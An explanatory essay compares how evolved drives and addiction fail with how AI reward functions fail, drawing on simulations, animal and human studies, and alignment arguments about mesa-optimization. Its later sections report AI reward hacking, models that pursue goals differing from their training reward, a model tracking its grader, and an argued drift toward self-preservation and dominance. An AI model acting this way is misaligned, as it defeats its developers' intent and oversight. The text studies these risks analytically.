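In the dark room, the fitness-only agent kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward penalized places where the agent's predictions were often wrong, so the agent with this reward took the longer way round. Sorg (2011) compares this penalty to anxiety in his thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*. The reward found for the dark room also worked well with the fan, at 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps. This suggests that a reward suited to an agent's limitations can be useful in more than one environment, though two small grids are weak evidence.

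The researchers built all of these worlds to expose a particular weakness. But Sorg and colleagues also used a standard test problem from other researchers, in which an agent must swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above a line. The usual reward is −1 for every step until the agent succeeds. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every setting except the one where the agent represented the arm's position most crudely.

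### What happens over longer lives

A short life is also a limitation. According to Singh and colleagues, a fitness-only reward would be enough for an agent that lived long enough in an unchanging world, if its learning method eventually found the best policy. But total fitness also depends on how well the agent does while it is still learning.

Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps in a world with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm adds 0.04 to the score and a fish adds 1. To catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn.

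The best reward function depended on the agent's lifetime. For lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it rewarded eating worms highly and penalized eating fish heavily, even though a fish is worth 25 times as much. The agent could have learned to fish, but wouldn't have lived long enough to make it worthwhile. From 26,000 steps, the best function rewarded fish and penalized worms, which stopped the agent from eating its bait. With a reward that matched the true values of worms and fish, apart from a constant added to every step, agents did best to stick to worms until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. Beyond that, both kinds of agent fished, and those with the best reward stayed about 450 points ahead, a shrinking share of the rising total scores.

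Agents with limited perception don't catch up this way. The fitness-only agent that couldn't see worms from a distance was still stuck after 200,000 steps, because its model couldn't represent which corridors it had already checked. A long-lived animal might therefore outgrow the need for a reward that only speeds up learning, but would still benefit from one that makes up for something it can't perceive.

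### Evolving reward functions

David Ackley and Michael Littman ran an early simulation, described in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), that was closer to natural selection, which can't work through a list of every possible reward function. Each simulated animal inherited one neural network that rated situations and stayed fixed for life, and another that chose actions and could learn. An improvement in the rating acted as a reward. The simulation had no separate fitness score. Animals reproduced if they gathered enough energy and died if they ran out. Populations that combined evolution with learning tended to last longer than populations with only one. Singh and colleagues describe this as evolving secondary rewards directly, presumably because the inherited network rates situations much as a value function does.

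Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming on the same grid with food and water. This method treats reward functions as small programs and produces new ones by varying those that have done best. The search found a better reward function than the best of the 3,240, because it could use any number instead of a fixed list of values. Letting the reward also depend on the agent's position slowed the search for about ten generations but led to a slightly better result. Adding two or four irrelevant random numbers slowed it only a little. Niekum presents these results in graphs and gives no numbers for the gains.

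In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) expect such searches to be most useful when environments differ from one another, when they change during an agent's life, or when lives are short. A note in William Langdon's genetic programming bibliography describes the searches' gains as slight in an unchanging world but larger in changing worlds and for short lives. This fits Sorg's explanation, since an agent with plenty of time in a stable world is less limited.

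The search takes a lot of computation. Giving each of the 3,240 reward functions one lifetime of 75,000 steps takes 243 million steps, which a designer could have used to train a single agent for longer. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) accounted for this computation by limiting the computing time for each decision. Agents that spent part of this time improving their own reward function did better than agents that spent all of it planning. An animal doesn't have to do this search itself, because it inherits a reward function that evolution found over its ancestors' lifetimes.

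AI researchers now use the same nested loops to design rewards. In *R^2E* (2026), a language model proposes reward functions, and the system keeps the five that score best on a measure hidden from the learning agent. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) also trains the model that proposes the rewards. Agents improved at household tasks and mathematics problems, including separate test tasks that weren't used to judge the rewards. *Habitats* (2026) evolves reward functions as short programs and trains a new policy for each one. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evolves how the weights on different rewards change as an agent matures.

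*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) is much closer to biology. Simulated prey and predators learn during their lives, and they inherit weights that determine how rewarding they find food, movement and the sight of other animals. As in Ackley and Littman's world, selection happens through births and deaths. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which resembles fear, but sometimes evolved a positive one.

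*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), by contrast, proposes rewarding agents directly for the survival and replication of their genes. In one version, each living relative adds to an agent's reward in proportion to the genes they share, so two relatives that each share three-quarters of its genes add 1.5 in total. The software can calculate this because it has access to every agent's genes.

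### From grid worlds to animals

These experiments show that a reward for something with no fitness value of its own, such as drinking or novelty, can make a learner fitter than a reward for fitness alone. Their setup also favored the fitness-only reward. In most of them, fitness was the number of meals or fed steps, so this reward worked much like hunger and a learner could receive it thousands of times in its life. A reward for offspring would be far rarer, so we expect it to do even worse.

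These simulations are much weaker evidence about how real drives evolved. The researchers decided what the reward could depend on, and they chose novelty because they expected it to help an agent that couldn't see the worm. The search then only had to find the right weights. Natural selection would first have had to produce a thirst sensor and connect it to the reward system. The prey that evolved a positive reward for seeing predators also show that selection doesn't always produce the drive we would expect.

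We can't assume the benefit would be the same size for people or animals either, because it depends on how limited the learner is, and these agents were very limited in some ways. Most people who couldn't see the worm would remember which corridor they had just checked, and would need no bonus for novelty to try another. Thirst in the grid only prevents eating, but real thirst can kill, so an animal has less time to learn what water is for.

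### Could any of these agents tamper with their reward?

The agents in the grid worlds couldn't wirehead. They could move, eat, drink or open boxes, but none of these actions could change the reward function or falsify its inputs. The experiments therefore don't test whether selection would produce a reward function that resists tampering.

Such a test would need a fitness measure that doesn't depend on the agent's hunger signal. Suppose one square of the 2009 grid had a switch that turned off this signal without any food. The original software measures fitness by counting the steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so an agent that stayed on the switch would get a perfect score, and the search would favour reward functions that led it there.

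If fitness counted meals instead, that agent would score almost zero. But none of the 3,240 reward functions could penalize the switch specifically, because they respond only to hunger and thirst. A reward function that could also detect the switch might evolve an aversion to it, as the prey evolved an aversion to predators. This would happen only if the switch was present during the search, because there would have been no selection against using a switch added afterwards.

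## Where inherited drives fail, and what keeps most animals from exploiting them

Drives can fail to promote an animal's fitness in much the same ways that rewards can fail to produce what a designer wants. An object can set off a sensor that evolved to detect something else, just as liquid nitrogen lowers the planet-cooling machine's readings. A change in the animal's surroundings can break the link between a reward and fitness, just as a proxy can fail when a robot starts behaving in unfamiliar ways. A drug or an electrode can act directly on the reward pathway. Yet most animals spend their lives feeding, mating and avoiding predators, so something must usually keep these failures small.

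### Sensors that accept the wrong object

In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with beer bottles. Females of this species are large, brown and shiny, with dimpled wing covers. The bottles were just as brown but much larger, and their rows of small glass bumps reflected light similarly to the dimples. The researchers laid four bottles on open ground and found six males on them within half an hour. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted none.

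Biologists call such an exaggerated object a supernormal stimulus. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In Niko Tinbergen's experiments, they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Selection shapes a detector only through the objects that an animal's ancestors met. If larger females lay more eggs, a male that prefers the larger of two females will tend to have more offspring, and his preference needs no upper limit as long as no female is as large as a bottle.

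The brewers didn't mean to fool beetles, but some false signals evolved because they fool other animals. A cuckoo chick hatches in another bird's nest and gets rid of the other eggs. In 1998, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble showed that its begging call sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers. The warblers brought less food to a blackbird chick than to a cuckoo chick of similar size, until the researchers played cuckoo calls beside the blackbird.

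Yohan John and colleagues argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023 that the same mechanism, which they call proxy failure, operates in ecology, economics and the brain. They claim that whenever incentives or selection depend on an imperfect measure of a goal, a pressure arises that makes the measure a worse guide to the goal. This idea is close to Goodhart's law. In colonial Hanoi, for example, the French authorities paid a bounty for each rat's tail, and people cut off the tails and let the rats go on breeding. Similarly, schools judged on test scores may teach to the test.

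The cuckoo fits this account well, because selection on cuckoos favours whatever call gets the most food out of warblers. The beer bottle fits less well, because bottles resembled beetles by accident and nothing was making their effect steadily worse. John and colleagues also stress that the failure is often only partial, and warblers do still raise plenty of their own young.

Saccharin was also an accidental discovery, made in 1879 when a chemist noticed a sweet taste on his hands. The receptor on the tongue that binds sugar also binds saccharin and sucralose, which supply practically no energy. Manufacturers have since searched for such molecules deliberately, so the pressure that John and colleagues describe now applies to sweet tastes.

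### When the surroundings change

A taste for sugar can also mislead people when the sugar is real. For most of human history, sweetness meant ripe fruit or honey, which were hard to get in large amounts. Now a person can buy enough sugar to supply a day's energy for very little money.

A 2019 experiment suggests that sugar is only part of the problem with modern food. Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a clinic for four weeks, eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two. Both diets offered the same calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people ate as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained about 0.9 kg, and they lost about as much on the unprocessed diet. The amount of sugar on offer can't explain this difference. People ate the ultra-processed food faster, and it had more calories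 per bite, so they may have eaten too much before they felt full.

Contraception lets people satisfy their desire for sex without having children. Before it was reliable, that desire and some affection for infants were enough to produce children. According to the United Nations' 2024 population estimates, women worldwide have about 2.3 children on average, down from about five in the 1960s. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population constant. South Korea's rate was about 0.75 in 2024.

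Having fewer children could still increase parents' fitness if those children did well enough to give them more grandchildren. In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this with records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and all their descendants. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, but their parents ended up with fewer descendants.

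It would be odd to call contraception a mistake, because couples who use it aren't deceived and get what they want. They fail only by the standard of reproductive fitness, and *Thou Art Godshatter* explains that nobody inherited a desire for fitness.

### Drugs and a value that keeps rising

Cocaine, nicotine and opioids act on the reward pathway and raise dopamine, while sweeteners and contraceptives leave the pathway itself unchanged. In a widely held theory, bursts of dopamine signal the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. This error shrinks to zero as an animal comes to expect an ordinary reward.

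Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modelled a drug as something that adds a surge D to this error, which no amount of expectation can cancel. Leaving out some details of discounting, the error becomes

δ = max{ r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D }.

In Redish's model, the prediction error after a drug never falls below D, the amount the drug itself adds, however high the learned value already is. Suppose a food and a drug each give a reward of r = 1, neither leads to anything else of value, and the step size is 0.1. For the drug, D is 0.025, the figure in one of Redish's simulations.

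| Times received | Learned value of the food | Learned value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

The food and the drug have nearly equal value at first. The food's value settles at 1, but the drug's passes 1 after about 36 doses and then rises by 0.0025 with each further dose, without limit. Redish's agents choose in proportion to value, so this agent would pick the drug over the food 54% of the time after 100 doses and 77% after 1,000. If the food were worth 3, the agent would pick the drug 53% of the time after 1,000 doses.

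This matches some facts about addiction. Animals choose cocaine less often when they are offered more food instead, and people choose it less often when they are offered more money, which may be why some treatment programmes succeed by paying patients in vouchers. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain rise for ever. He found similar behaviour when each dose weakened the effect of dopamine by 1%, which keeps the values finite.

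There is evidence against several implications of Redish's model. If a rat has learned that a bell signals food, and a light is later presented along with the bell, the rat learns little about the light. This effect, called blocking, occurs because the rat already expects the food, so the food causes no prediction error. Redish predicted that blocking would not happen with cocaine, because the drug always causes an error. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, cite experiments in which it does happen with addictive drugs.

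Their own experiment tested the core of Redish's theory. They trained rats on one tone that came before sugar water and another that came before an injection of the opioid remifentanil, and recorded from the rats' dopamine neurons. If the value of a drug cue keeps rising, the drug tone should cause a bigger response than the sugar tone. In 21 neurons, the responses did not differ significantly, although the rats would work harder for the drug than for the sugar. Neurons from these rats responded more strongly than neurons from drug-free rats to the sugar tone, and even to a tone that predicted nothing, so opioids seem to strengthen responses to cues in general. This is the most direct evidence on whether drug cues keep gaining value, and it counts against Redish, though the sample is small and he had based his assumptions on cocaine.

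The equation also implies that punishment has no effect. If a dose came with a reward of −5, δ would still be D, so the drug's value would still rise. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* objects that animals ignore such harm only after long use of a drug. In its own model, which has several levels of valuation, an abstract level controls early drug use and responds to punishment, while a lower level's preference for the drug builds up slowly. According to the review *Disordered gambling*, Redish's model also implies that only drugs can produce an addicted state, yet some people seem to become addicted to gambling, which puts no chemical into the brain.

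Redish later moved to a broader account in *A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008), which treats addiction as the result of several weaknesses in how the brain makes decisions. The 2004 model still usefully describes what would happen if a learner could never come to expect part of a reward, but most addiction probably doesn't work that way.

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to apply Redish's idea to machines. Their agents played Snake, a game in which a snake grows with each seed it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that gave more reward than a seed but made the snake grow much faster. Agents offered a rewarding drug scored worse than those offered a drug with no reward, and ate slightly more drugs than seeds. But this drug is an ordinary reward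 followed by a delayed harm, which an agent can in principle learn to predict, so the experiment doesn't test Redish's idea of a surge that learning can't cancel. Behzadan and colleagues also misapply their own formula, which guarantees addiction only if the drug's reward is more than 55 times a seed's. Their strongest drug gave 6 times a seed's reward.

### Satiety

Most rewards stop being rewarding after a while. Tomasik (2014) argues that a reinforcement learner without satiety or boredom might exploit the first good thing it found until it died of exhaustion or thirst. The tenth meal of the day adds less to fitness than the first, so it makes sense that it is less rewarding.

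Fullness depends mainly on signals from beyond the mouth. In 1974, Robert Young and colleagues fitted rats with a tube that drained liquid food from the stomach as they swallowed it. The rats tasted and swallowed as usual but kept eating long after they would normally have stopped. Many of Olds's rats were in a similar position, since the current put no food in their stomachs.

Even drugs can produce a kind of satiety. Rats that inject themselves usually pause for a regular interval after each dose. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, in *A stimulus-control account of regulated drug intake in rats*, suggest that the rats may have learned that another injection brings no further reward while the drug's effect is still high. This spaces out the doses but doesn't stop the rat from taking the next one.

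Satiety should at least make tampering less rewarding, because a fully satisfied need yields no more reward. Metoyer tested whether this is enough to keep artificial agents from tampering. The agents had three needs, which were to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew at every step. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an agent received a reward equal to any reduction in the drive. It also received up to 1 for completing a task. One task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the other was to use a key to reach a ball. Some agents could also take an action that set all three needs to zero.

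Agents learned the first task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. They learned the other task in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of the 20 with it.

Unlike in the ordinary case of wireheading, tampering here gave less reward than doing the task. Relief could never total more than the 0.75 the agent started with. A typical shortest solution to the first task takes 17 of the 640 steps allowed and gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or about 0.98. An agent could also collect both rewards. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of this task and found a strategy for each that pressed the reset once or twice, solved the task, and earned at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained agents earned about 0.7. The reward therefore favoured solving the task, but the agents failed to learn to do so.

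Metoyer offers an explanation but has not tested it. An agent that chooses at random among seven actions presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. This keeps its needs low, so it collects most of the 0.75 without learning anything. Reaching the goal earns more reward, but a random agent rarely gets there, and the frequent small rewards for pressing may mask the occasional large one. Nearly all the agents reached the goal by chance early in training, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned how to get there before failing.

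The agents also did not come to favour the reset action. When their needs grew slowly, they chose it on 6% to 10% of steps, compared with 14% for random choice, and their overall behaviour stayed close to random. They seem to have had too little incentive to start learning, whereas the term "wireheading" suggests that they pursued the reset.

A small penalty for each press solved the problem. In one version of the first task, agents succeeded in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty and in 3 with a penalty of 0.01 per press. With a penalty of 0.1, they succeeded in all 20, though they learned more slowly than agents without the action. Seven of those 20 still pressed at least once per attempt, so agents could succeed at the task even when the penalty didn't eliminate tampering.

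Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards and tested only one learning algorithm in two small worlds. The result still undermines the argument that satiety protects animals because a limited reward can never be worth a life. That argument describes the best strategy, which an animal would still have to learn. The effect of having to give something up for the false reward may also be relevant to animals, since most of the false rewards they meet take some effort to find.

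### A check after swallowing

The gut gives an animal a second measurement of its food, after taste. In 2020, Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues offered mice sugar water and an equally sweet solution of the sweetener acesulfame K. At first the mice drank about equal amounts of both, but within two days they were drinking almost only the sugar water. Sugar in the intestine activates nerve cells that send signals to the brainstem. When the researchers silenced the brainstem cells that receive these signals, the mice did not develop the preference. Mice that couldn't taste sweetness still learned to prefer the sugar.

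A sweetener therefore fools a mouse for only a day or so if real sugar is available, because the mouse learns from both the tongue's fast estimate and the gut's later one. The gut acts like a second sensor in a machine, one that is unaffected by the corruption of the first.

But the gut sensor is also a proxy. It responded to a modified form of glucose that the body can't use for energy, so a chemist could presumably design a sweetener that also activates the gut sensor. The sensor also changes what a mouse prefers without making sweetness unpleasant, and many people go on enjoying diet drinks for years.

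Signals from the gut can also help an animal avoid poison. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling reported that rats made ill after drinking flavoured water then avoided the flavour, and later experiments showed that rats can learn this even when the illness begins hours after they drink. Neither check is much help against an injected drug, which reaches the brain without passing through the gut.

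### Many drives instead of one score

An animal with several drives loses something if it satisfies only one of them. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a reply to John and colleagues, call this a central defence against proxy failure. The hypothalamus contains separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and people add many learned goals. Each is a poor proxy for fitness, but Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that together they track fitness better than any one of them would if pursued to excess. They compare the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, to a parliament that settles disputes between goals. On this view, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on one goal.

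They argue for this in their reply without testing it, but choice experiments with rats support it. In 2007, Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. About 94% preferred the saccharin. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues found that rats trained to take methamphetamine or heroin nearly always chose a few moments with another rat instead when they could have only one. The older studies that made drugs look irresistible usually offered the animal nothing else to do. The cocaine result is an awkward example, though, because the saccharin that drew the rats away from the drug also exploits a proxy, sweetness, without providing calories.

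Separate drives protect an animal only against failures that affect one of them. A false food signal doesn't change thirst, so a thirsty animal still looks for water. But the drives seem to share much of the machinery that teaches the brain what is worth repeating, including dopamine, and having separate drives doesn't protect against a drug that acts on that shared machinery. The robot that asked its question three times had the same problem, because every answer came from the same supervisor it had deceived.

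### Getting at the reward pathway

Most animals can't tamper with their own reward pathway. Tomasik points out that they don't know how their rewards work and couldn't change them at will if they did. An antelope running from a lion can't decide to feel as though it were resting in the shade. He thinks beliefs have the same protection, because no nerves run from the parts of the brain that make deliberate choices to the connections that store beliefs. People can still change their beliefs indirectly, for example by reading only news that agrees with them.

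People who get access to these signals sometimes exploit them. Paul Brand's patients switched off the shocks that protected their hands. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had treated her chronic pain by implanting an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station near the centre of the brain. The electrode also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Her case suggests that ordinary people can respond as Olds's rats did, but one patient can't show how common this would be, and many people with electrodes in other places do nothing of the kind.

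Drugs have become much easier to get since people learned to purify and inject them. Chewing a coca leaf releases cocaine slowly, while smoking or injecting the purified drug delivers it to the brain in seconds. According to the United Nations' *A special event on the presentation of the 2026 World Drug Report* (2026), traffickers offered 755 new psychoactive substances in 2024, 118 of them for the first time, and manufacturers produced nearly five times as much cocaine as ten years earlier.

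Deterrents still matter, as they did for Metoyer's agents, though less dramatically. The World Health Organization estimates that a 10% rise in the price of tobacco reduces consumption by about 4% in rich countries. But a reset action with no deterrent differs from an expensive cigarette in many ways, and smokers already have the habit that the deterrent is supposed to prevent.

### Aims that oppose tampering

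An agent that judges changes by its present goals may refuse to tamper with its reward, and people often seem to reason this way. Tomasik writes a parent's utility as the parent's own happiness plus half of each child's happiness. A machine that provided perfect illusions would raise the parent's own happiness but leave the children without a parent, so the parent has a reason to refuse it.

Surveys partly support this. When Dan Weijers put Robert Nozick's version of the experience machine to students in a study published in 2014, 84% said they would not plug in. But in 2010 Felipe De Brigard had asked the reverse question, telling people that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. If people mainly valued contact with reality, nearly all of them should have left. They may be attached to the life and relationships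 they have, whether real or simulated. That attachment would still protect someone who has never wireheaded, but it would discourage someone already wireheading from stopping.

Smoking gives better evidence, because it concerns what people do. Once nicotine has reinforced the habit, sincerely wanting to stop is usually not enough. In 2022, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two-thirds of American adults who smoked wanted to stop and just over half had tried in the past year, but fewer than one in ten had succeeded.

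We would expect this from Turner's argument, because an agent's other values protect it best if it has them before it first presses the reward button. The United Nations' presentation similarly reports that people who start using drugs earlier are at higher risk. They may also differ in other ways, such as having more troubled homes, so the figures don't show that age itself causes the higher risk.

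### Continued selection

Natural selection can correct a drive that has become harmful, given enough generations. Poisonous cane toads arrived in Australia in 1935, and native black snakes died from eating them. In 2006, Ben Phillips and Richard Shine found that black snakes from areas with toads tolerated more of the poison and were less willing to eat a toad than snakes from areas without them. This reluctance arose in fewer than 23 generations and was probably inherited, because the researchers couldn't teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toads.

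Some people have a comparable defence against alcohol. A variant of the gene ALDH2, common in East Asia, slows the breakdown of a toxic product of alcohol, so drinking causes flushing and nausea. People with two copies hardly ever become alcoholics. Nobody has established that the variant spread because it protects against alcoholism, and it protects less well when drinking is a social duty. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues found that the share of Japanese alcoholics with one copy rose from 2.5% in 1979 to 13% in 1992. The variant's frequency in the population can't have changed that much in 13 years, so the social pressure to drink had presumably grown.

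Natural selection is far too slow to have adapted human drives to recent inventions. Suppose 1% of people carry a gene that makes them want children more, and they have 10% more children than everyone else. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to others grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so carriers become half the population after ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. At 27 years a generation, that is about 1,300 years, and the contraceptive pill has been on sale only since 1960. Selection must also be strong enough to overcome chance, and drug deaths that occur after people have had their children contribute little to it.

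### How many people wirehead?

An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2% of people aged 15 to 64, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). According to the United Nations' presentation, 63 million people had a drug use disorder, and one in 12 of them received any treatment. Those 63 million are about a fifth of users and roughly 1.2% of people in this age range.

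These figures leave out legal drugs. Health Policy Watch's *Half a million dead, one in twelve treated* notes that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and alcohol about 2.6 million, while the United Nations attributes about half a million deaths in 2023 to other drugs. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.2 billion people use tobacco and that 400 million have an alcohol use disorder.

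Few people give up nearly everything else for a drug or an electrode, so in that sense most people do not wirehead. But a large share of adults use alcohol, nicotine or caffeine to act on their reward pathways while continuing to work, so the claim is much weaker if it means that people leave those pathways alone.

Lack of access is probably enough to explain why so few wild animals wirehead. They rarely find a concentrated drug and can't make one, and many lab animals use an electrode or a catheter heavily when researchers give them one. But lack of access can't explain why most people who can easily buy drugs or alcohol don't become dependent. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated from a large American survey that 9% of people who try cannabis eventually become dependent on it, compared with 21% for cocaine, 23% for alcohol and 68% for nicotine.

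Competing rewards and aims seem to best explain why some people avoid drug dependence. About a fifth of American soldiers in Vietnam became addicted to heroin or another opiate during the war. Lee Robins followed them up and found that only about 5% of those who had been addicted became addicted again in their first year at home. The returning soldiers had lost a cheap supply and regained their families and jobs, so the study can't separate the effect of access from that of other rewards. But it shows that a history of strong drug reward isn't enough by itself to cause relapse.

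This explanation also fits nicotine's high figure. Injecting heroin several times a day makes it hard to hold a job or look after children, so people who want to do these things have an immediate reason to refuse it. A cigarette takes five minutes and leaves the smoker able to do both. The harm usually comes decades later, when hunger, pain and the smoker's other aims can do little to stop the habit.

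## What the comparison with evolution shows about training AI

People smoke, use contraception and drink diet cola, although none of these does much to spread their genes. Many writers on AI treat such behaviour as a warning that training an AI to be helpful might produce an AI that wants something else, just as natural selection favoured only the spread of genes but produced minds that want other things. The strength of this warning depends on which part of AI development evolution resembles, and writers often switch between two answers.

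### Two comparisons

Evolution resembles an engineer who writes a reward function. In this comparison, the inherited circuits for pain, hunger and sweetness are the reward function, and a person's life is the training.

In the training comparison, evolution resembles the training itself. Selection changes which genes are common according to how many copies they leave, much as a training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) according to its score. The human is the finished model, and modern life is what happens after release. The taste for sugar shows how differently the two comparisons assign the parts:

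| | Designer comparison | Training comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | An engineer who writes the reward function | The training algorithm |
| Fitness | The engineer's intended goal | The reward used in training |
| Pleasure in sweetness | Part of the reward function | A goal of the trained model |
| A person's life | Training | Use after training |
| Drinking diet cola | Reward hacking | Pursuing a goal that matched the reward only during training |

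If evolution is like a designer writing a reward function, the fault lies in the reward function. On that view, agents will exploit gaps between what developers want and what they reward, as the boat that circled for power-ups did, and a better reward function will help. If evolution is instead like a training process, nothing was wrong with the reward, because selection acted on fitness itself, yet people still came to want sugar. On this view, developers could reward exactly the right thing and still get a model with the wrong goal.

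In a separate argument based on evolution, Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. *The Selfish Machine?* by Boudry and Friederich examines this claim. The claim concerns what competition might do to future AI systems, so it could be true even if human evolution were no guide to training.

### The human example as a warning

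Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) first formally stated the comparison between evolution and training in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training process the base optimizer, and they call the trained model a mesa-optimizer if it itself searches for plans that score well on some objective. That objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, rather than one that programmers wrote. In their example, evolution is the base optimizer, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and a person's decision not to have children shows that the two have different objectives. Plants aren't mesa-optimizers because they only follow rules that selection has favoured.

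A maze example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how a machine's objective could come to differ from the reward used to train it. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward can't favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent would skilfully go to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call matching the model's objective to the reward "inner alignment", and matching the reward to the programmers' intentions "outer alignment".

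In a footnote, they call the biology an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely much more on the comparison with evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes evolution as the book's cautionary tale against the natural assumption that developers who keep selecting friendly AIs will end up with friendly AIs. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the core claim as being that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing how it was trained. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but that the small gap between what they pursued and what was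 good for them grew large when they could make Oreos and Doritos. He expects helpful AIs to change in a similar way when they gain new options.

The book also argues that the details of human taste would have been hard to predict. An alien who knew how it evolved might expect people to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not think of ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* reports that one reader made the dish and liked it. So the alien would have been right about fat, sugar and salt, and would mainly have missed that people like the food frozen. A roughly correct prediction may not be enough, though, since sucralose also tastes close to sugar but is useless as food.

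Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction of human extinction on more than the comparison with evolution. They also argue that some mismatches will be hard to find or repair, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built further AIs. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the book gives little justification for its claim that AIs will be seriously misaligned however developers train them. This seems right as a criticism of the analogy, because one case in which selection for fitness produced other desires shows that this can happen, but not that it nearly always will.

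### How closely developers can supervise

Pope (2023) argues against the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He assumes that a brain updates itself at least twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in the first 20 years of life. Selection acts once in that time, by determining which genes reach the next generation, so it can't correct what a person learns. If a couple buys condoms, for example, nothing in either brain detects the lost fitness and corrects the habit. A developer can adjust a model after every small batch of answers, and can change the reward the same day if the model starts to misbehave. Pope thinks we should expect indifference to fitness from a process that builds a learner, gives it a reward that doesn't include the goal, and makes no corrections during its lifetime; he sees no reason for a developer to copy that process.

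Pope also rejects the comparison of ancestral life to training and modern life to deployment. Nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment, and a child who grows up with ice cream learns from eating it. Ancient and modern people are the products of separate training runs in different surroundings, so comparing them can't show how a single trained model behaves when its surroundings change. In effect, Pope compares evolution to the designer of a training process instead of to the training itself.

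Pope mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", a predicted jump in AI abilities that leaves safety methods behind. He attributes the corresponding jump in human history to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of this history misleading. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, so Pope is wrong that other animals pass information between generations only through genes. But this mistake matters more for predicting how fast abilities grow than for predicting what a trained mind wants. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to his conclusion that forecasters shouldn't cite evolution for anything, arguing that the same standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases.

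Pope is right that evolution supervised human learning very badly, which makes it a poor guide to how often training will fail. But frequent correction helps only when the reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad. If every door was red, a developer could update the maze agent a billion times and no update would favour seeking doors over seeking red things. OpenAI's o3 model is a more realistic example. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, it followed its beliefs about the grader much more closely late in training, and closer supervision by the grader seems to have strengthened this tendency.

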